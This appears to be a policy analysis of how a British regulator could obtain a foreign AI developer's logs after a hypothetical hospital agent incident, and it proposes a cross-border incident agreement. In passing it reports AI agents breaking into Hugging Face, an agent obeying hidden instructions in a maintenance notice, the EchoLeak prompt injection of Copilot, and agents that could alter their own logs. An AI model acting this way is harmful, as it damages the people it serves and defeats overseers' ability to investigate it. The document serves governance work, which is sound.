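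The scenario is plausible. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, other developers' systems misbehaved in similar ways. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account that put the number of incidents in the tens of thousands.

The regulator can start domestically with the hospitals, which have their own record of the agent's commands and can consent to the developer releasing the rest of their traffic. That might explain what the agent did, but not why the model misjudged the situation. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar gap in the case of EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email with hidden instructions cause Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal private data. The public advisories showed that Copilot's defenses had missed the instructions, but an outside investigator would have needed the reasoning traces and the change logs for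 those defenses to find out why.

### The five channels compared

Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on who has the power to halt harmful AI systems. The test therefore assumes that Parliament has given the health regulator the equivalent of Ofcom's existing power to demand documents. In the column on local representatives, the hospitals are in France instead, because the duty to have one comes from EU law. The last column uses a hypothetical AI version of the securities regulators' memorandum.

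| | Treaty request | Executive agreement | Direct order | Local representative | Regulators' memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Usually prosecutors | Police and other listed investigators | The health regulator | The EU's AI Office | The health regulator, through an American counterpart |
| What they must show | A suspected crime, and probable cause for content | A crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and a specific account | That it needs the records and the demand is proportionate | That the records are necessary to check compliance with the AI Act | A possible breach of the rules the memorandum covers |
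| Records within reach | All three, in principle | Action traces and perhaps flags | All three, unless US law protects the traces | Change records and flags; traces are open to dispute | Change records, and flags that don't reveal what users wrote |
| Expected time | 4 to 10 months (estimate) | 7 days after service, which can come up to 3 months after the judge's order | 20 days if the developer answers (estimate); 8 months if it goes to court (estimate) | No published figure; 10 days for orders in criminal cases | No published figure |
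| Who can refuse | The US Justice Department or a US judge | A British judge, the Home Office or the US Justice Department | The developer, in practice | The developer, in practice | The American regulator |
| What follows a refusal | Diplomacy | A treaty request | Fines or limits on sales in Britain | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model in extreme cases | Reasons and consultation |
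| Result for the hospitals | Fails, because there is no crime | Fails, because there is no crime | Can begin on March 2 | Can begin on March 2 | Unavailable, because no US agency has the power |

The treaty estimate combines the FBI's 2016 to 2020 average for its own part of the work with the American average from 2013. The 20 days are the time Italy gave DeepSeek to answer, and the eight months are roughly how long Ofcom's dispute with Meta, TikTok and X lasted.

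The treaty and the executive agreement offer the strongest legal support, but neither is available to the regulator. The channels it can use, which don't require a crime, depend on what the developer would lose by refusing. A developer with hospital customers has a lot to lose in Britain, so it would probably answer. By March 31 the regulator might well have the action traces, released with the hospitals' consent, and a letter explaining the February update. The developer would be more likely to contest a request for the underlying change records, and without them the regulator would know what the agent did but would have to rely on the developer's explanation of why.

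### Changing one fact at a time

**A criminal suspect appears.** The police discover that a dismissed contractor hid instructions in a maintenance notice that the agent read. Impairing a computer without authorization carries up to ten years in prison in England, so the police can use the executive agreement. They can immediately ask the developer to preserve the logs, then seek an order for the traces in the hospitals' account. The regulator still can't apply for one, so it depends on the police to share what they get. The change records require a treaty request, which would probably take until at least July. A suspect could also distract from the safety question, since an agent that obeys hidden instructions is dangerous whoever wrote them.

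**The developer is Chinese.** The US–UK agreement is irrelevant, and the developer probably needs official approval to release records kept in mainland China. The regulator's best chance is to restrict sales until the developer answers, as South Korea did with some success. If the developer handles British traffic in London, the regulator may get the action traces but not the change records. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Britain could hope for a similar channel, but a channel for warnings would not entitle it to any records.

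**The developer's government objects.** The US government can refuse a request made under a treaty or a memorandum, and can declare that the executive agreement no longer covers orders of this kind. The direct order remains valid in Britain, and the objection alone doesn't forbid the developer to hand over its change records. But a company that sells to the US government might prefer a British fine to a dispute with that government.

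**The logs are gone.** The regulator writes on April 5, after the developer has deleted the ordinary traces from March 1. The change records should survive, and any exchange that the filters flagged may survive too. Investigators could try to repeat the incident with the old model and the hospitals' record of commands, but without the full inputs they couldn't be sure they had reproduced it. No channel can recover a deleted log, so any remedy has to apply before the deletion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned.

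**The model is open-weight and another company hosts it.** A British cloud company runs the model for the hospitals, so the regulator can order the records from a local business. If the host ran no safety filter, the records will contain no safety flags. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, argues that responsibility for open models should depend on who actually controls the models, interfaces, permissions and applications. On that principle, the host would have to answer most of the regulator's questions. If the host were American, the regulator would again need help to get the logs.

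The open-weight case is the easiest of the five for the regulator, because most of the evidence is in Britain. Having a suspect helps the police more than the regulator, and the other three changes leave the regulator worse off.

### What governments and researchers have proposed

Most published proposals for cooperation on AI incidents concern reports and warnings. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses. The pilot would start with common categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow, but EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* gives no timetable. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a month earlier the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission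 had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

Other proposals would make evidence easier to compare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends compatible event records and shared investigation procedures, so that investigators can connect an event with whoever supplied the model, the hardware and later modifications. It does not expect countries to adopt identical laws. Chatham House suggests that the UN Office on Digital and Emerging Technology could write protocols for cross-border incidents without waiting for a treaty.

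Shared reports would help the British regulator if another country's hospitals had already had the same problem. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after their systems go wrong. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that even the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation. If the developer's report blamed the hospitals' software, the regulator would need the original records to check that claim.

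The proposal closest to compelling disclosure of logs comes from The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. In May 2026 it published a report on cross-border incident infrastructure by Caio Vieira Machado, George Gor and Omer Bilgin. *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the publication, describes the report's six pillars as a response to inadequate ways of sharing and managing risks. According to *The Law of Stop*, the report recommends giving bodies expected to act on incidents statutory access to incident data. That could include a developer's logs if lawmakers defined the data broadly enough. A British statute would still have limited force in California, so the countries involved would also need an agreement.

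Many countries would have little to contribute yet. The World Internet Conference found that only six of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for a group of tasks that includes cross-border enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the 20 jurisdictions it covered, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

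### An incident agreement on the CLOUD Act model

The executive agreements are a useful starting point because they let an order go straight to the company. In CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, Salgado and Matt Perault point out that governments can adjust many of the terms, including which crimes, agencies and targets an agreement covers. They are discussing narrower agreements, for countries the United States trusts less than Britain. An incident agreement would instead have to go beyond the CLOUD Act, by covering both the developer's own records and cases without a crime.

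The table below sets out one possible design. The final column concerns an agreement with the United States.

| Clause | CLOUD Act agreement | Incident agreement | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious crime | Serious harm or disruption, with credible evidence that an AI system contributed | New US legislation for users' content; an agreement for other records |
| Who may ask | Authorities investigating crime | Regulators that each side names in an annex | An agreement, if the regulators already have the powers at home |
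| Preservation | A request to keep users' data | An immediate, binding notice that also covers internal records and the model version | New US legislation to bind the developer |
| Internal safety records | Outside the agreement | Flags, review notes, change records and evaluation results | New US legislation to compel them |
| Privacy | Limits on data about Americans | Removal of names and unrelated conversations before release | An agreement |
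| Trade secrets | Little need, because orders seek users' data | Inspection on the developer's premises, and limits on copying | An agreement, plus protection from public-records requests |
| Use in prosecution | Permission for some sensitive cases | No use of employees' compelled answers against them | Legislation on both sides, to bind the courts |
| Objections | The company, then the two governments | The same order, with fixed deadlines | An agreement; legislation for any appeal to a US court |

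Existing definitions of a reportable incident would fit the hospital case poorly. The AI Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible, and the hospitals were working again the next day. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a much higher bar for catastrophic harm, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to GovAI, Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below their reporting threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be.

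The EU's rules for technology failures at financial firms are a better model. Their thresholds include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and effects in at least two member states. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) recommends these thresholds because they are measurable and graduated. If meeting one threshold were enough, the hospital outage would qualify because it affected 140,000 patients, although it lasted only 19 hours.

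Gomez and colleagues also proposed eight criteria of their own for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and tested them on ten cases. The criteria allow several small incidents with the same root cause to count as one. This would cover harms such as Grok's sexualized deepfakes, which reached about 6,700 images an hour at their peak. But a regulator usually can't establish a common root cause until it has seen the developer's records. The trigger should therefore depend on what the regulator can observe without those records, such as similar failures at several customers of the same developer.

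A test for an international response would also miss some cases in which investigators need foreign records. The criteria excluded a public safety case that Gomez and colleagues label "failed escalation of credible risk signal", a description that would fit the Tumbler Ridge shooting. No other country had to help contain it, but Canadian authorities still needed OpenAI's records.

CSIS suggests limiting some agreements to agencies with a record of high-quality investigations and meaningful oversight. An AI safety institute would often understand the records best, but The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) notes that governments designed these institutes for technical support, not enforcement. Each country could name a regulator and let its institute advise. A single national office could check every request before it went out, as the British Home Office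 does. Before admitting a country, the others could verify, as securities regulators do, that its regulator can compel the same records.

**Preservation.** The notice should take effect when the developer receives it, before the full request arrives. It could last 90 days with one extension, like the American rule for communications providers. It should also require the developer to keep a copy that the agent cannot alter. *The Law of Stop* warns that records are vulnerable if an agent can change or delete them, and the hospitals' agent could lock people out of their own systems.

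**Internal safety records.** The Stored Communications Act doesn't protect the change records, so an agreement that only lifted the Act's restrictions would add almost nothing. Congress would have to let an American agency order the records on a foreign regulator's behalf, as it let the SEC do in 1988. For the action traces, Congress would have to amend the CLOUD Act, because section 2523 restricts orders to serious crime.

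**Privacy and trade secrets.** The hospitals' traces would contain patients' details, so the developer or an independent team should replace names with codes before sending them. Searches of other customers' logs and inspections of sensitive code would take place on the developer's premises. *The Law of Stop* recommends confidentiality rules modeled on Article 78 of the AI Act, but adds that a developer should not be able to avoid scrutiny just by calling its material sensitive. The developer should have to say which parts are secret and offer another way to examine them.

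**Objections and deadlines.** To be of use to the hospitals, the procedure has to finish within 30 days. A possible timetable would be:

1. March 2: the regulator sends the preservation notice.
2. March 5: it sends the full request to the developer and the American agency.
3. March 12: the developer's time to object runs out.
4. March 22: the American agency decides any objection.
5. March 26: the developer produces the records.

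The seven days for an objection match the British production deadline, and the ten days for a decision match the time an EU government has to object to some orders under the e-Evidence Regulation. If the agency misses its deadline, the request should go ahead, so that a staff shortage cannot amount to a refusal. An objection to one record should not delay the others.

Governments could adopt part of this without waiting for Congress. They could exchange contact points, agree on formats and confidentiality, and ask developers to commit to the timetable. The United States could also promise not to treat a qualifying request as censorship or an unfair trade practice, which would remove one reason for a developer to refuse, though it would not compel an answer.

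### Objections to the agreement

The most serious objection is that repressive governments would abuse an incident agreement. CSIS imagines Iran ordering Microsoft to wiretap a dissident's email, and defends American blocking rules because they let the company refuse. A government might similarly call a chatbot's account of a massacre an "incident" that threatened public order, then demand the flags to find out who had asked about it. Strict admission rules would help, as would two safeguards that CSIS proposes for the CLOUD Act: giving the Justice Department a copy of each demand, and a right to suspend the agreement immediately after misuse.

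The agreement could also exclude harm that comes only from what a chatbot says. This would protect dissidents, but it would leave out cases where a chatbot encourages suicide or violence. A compromise would keep those cases in the agreement but limit requests to the developer's policies, staff decisions and aggregate counts. Investigators who needed a particular person's conversations would still have to use the criminal channels.

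A second worry is self-incrimination, which mainly concerns the developer's employees. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that British prosecutors had violated a businessman's right to a fair trial by using answers that government inspectors had forced him to give. The court distinguished those answers from documents that already existed. The agreement could make the same distinction by letting the regulator use an existing review note to order safety improvements but barring prosecutors from using a reviewer's compelled explanation of that note against the reviewer.

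Prosecutors who wanted the note itself should have to get it through the treaty or another criminal channel. Otherwise they could ask a regulator to collect evidence they lacked probable cause to obtain.

Developers may also keep less candid records if foreign regulators can read them. Employees who expect their messages to reach London might phone each other instead, or copy a lawyer into every discussion. The Future Society reports that participants at a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts said punitive rules discourage companies from disclosing incidents at all. They also expected purely mandatory reporting to produce poor reports, and purely voluntary reporting to leave out serious harms.

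This objection is strong for staff discussions but weak for action traces and automated flags, because software generates these regardless of who may read them. Even for discussions, the extra effect may be modest, since plaintiffs in American lawsuits can already demand internal messages. Lawmakers could reduce it further by requiring a short written reason for each important safety decision. An employee could still write an uninformative reason, but leaving it out would breach the requirement.

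The hardest objection to overcome may be that the United States would give up some control over its own companies. Change records could reveal weaknesses that a hostile government might exploit, and foreign regulators might use incidents to press American developers into adopting foreign safety rules. The objection procedure partly addresses these risks, because the American agency could withhold a dangerous detail or let investigators see it only in the United States. To block a whole investigation, the agency would have to give a reason for each record.

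The American government would have more to gain if the agreement also covered foreign models that American hospitals use. Salgado's argument for executive agreements, that a lawful route gives governments less reason to coerce companies, applies here too. A developer might well prefer answering a request that has a deadline and a right to object over losing its British customers. Congress would need to share that view, but bills pending there in October 2026 would let American companies sue foreign regulators.
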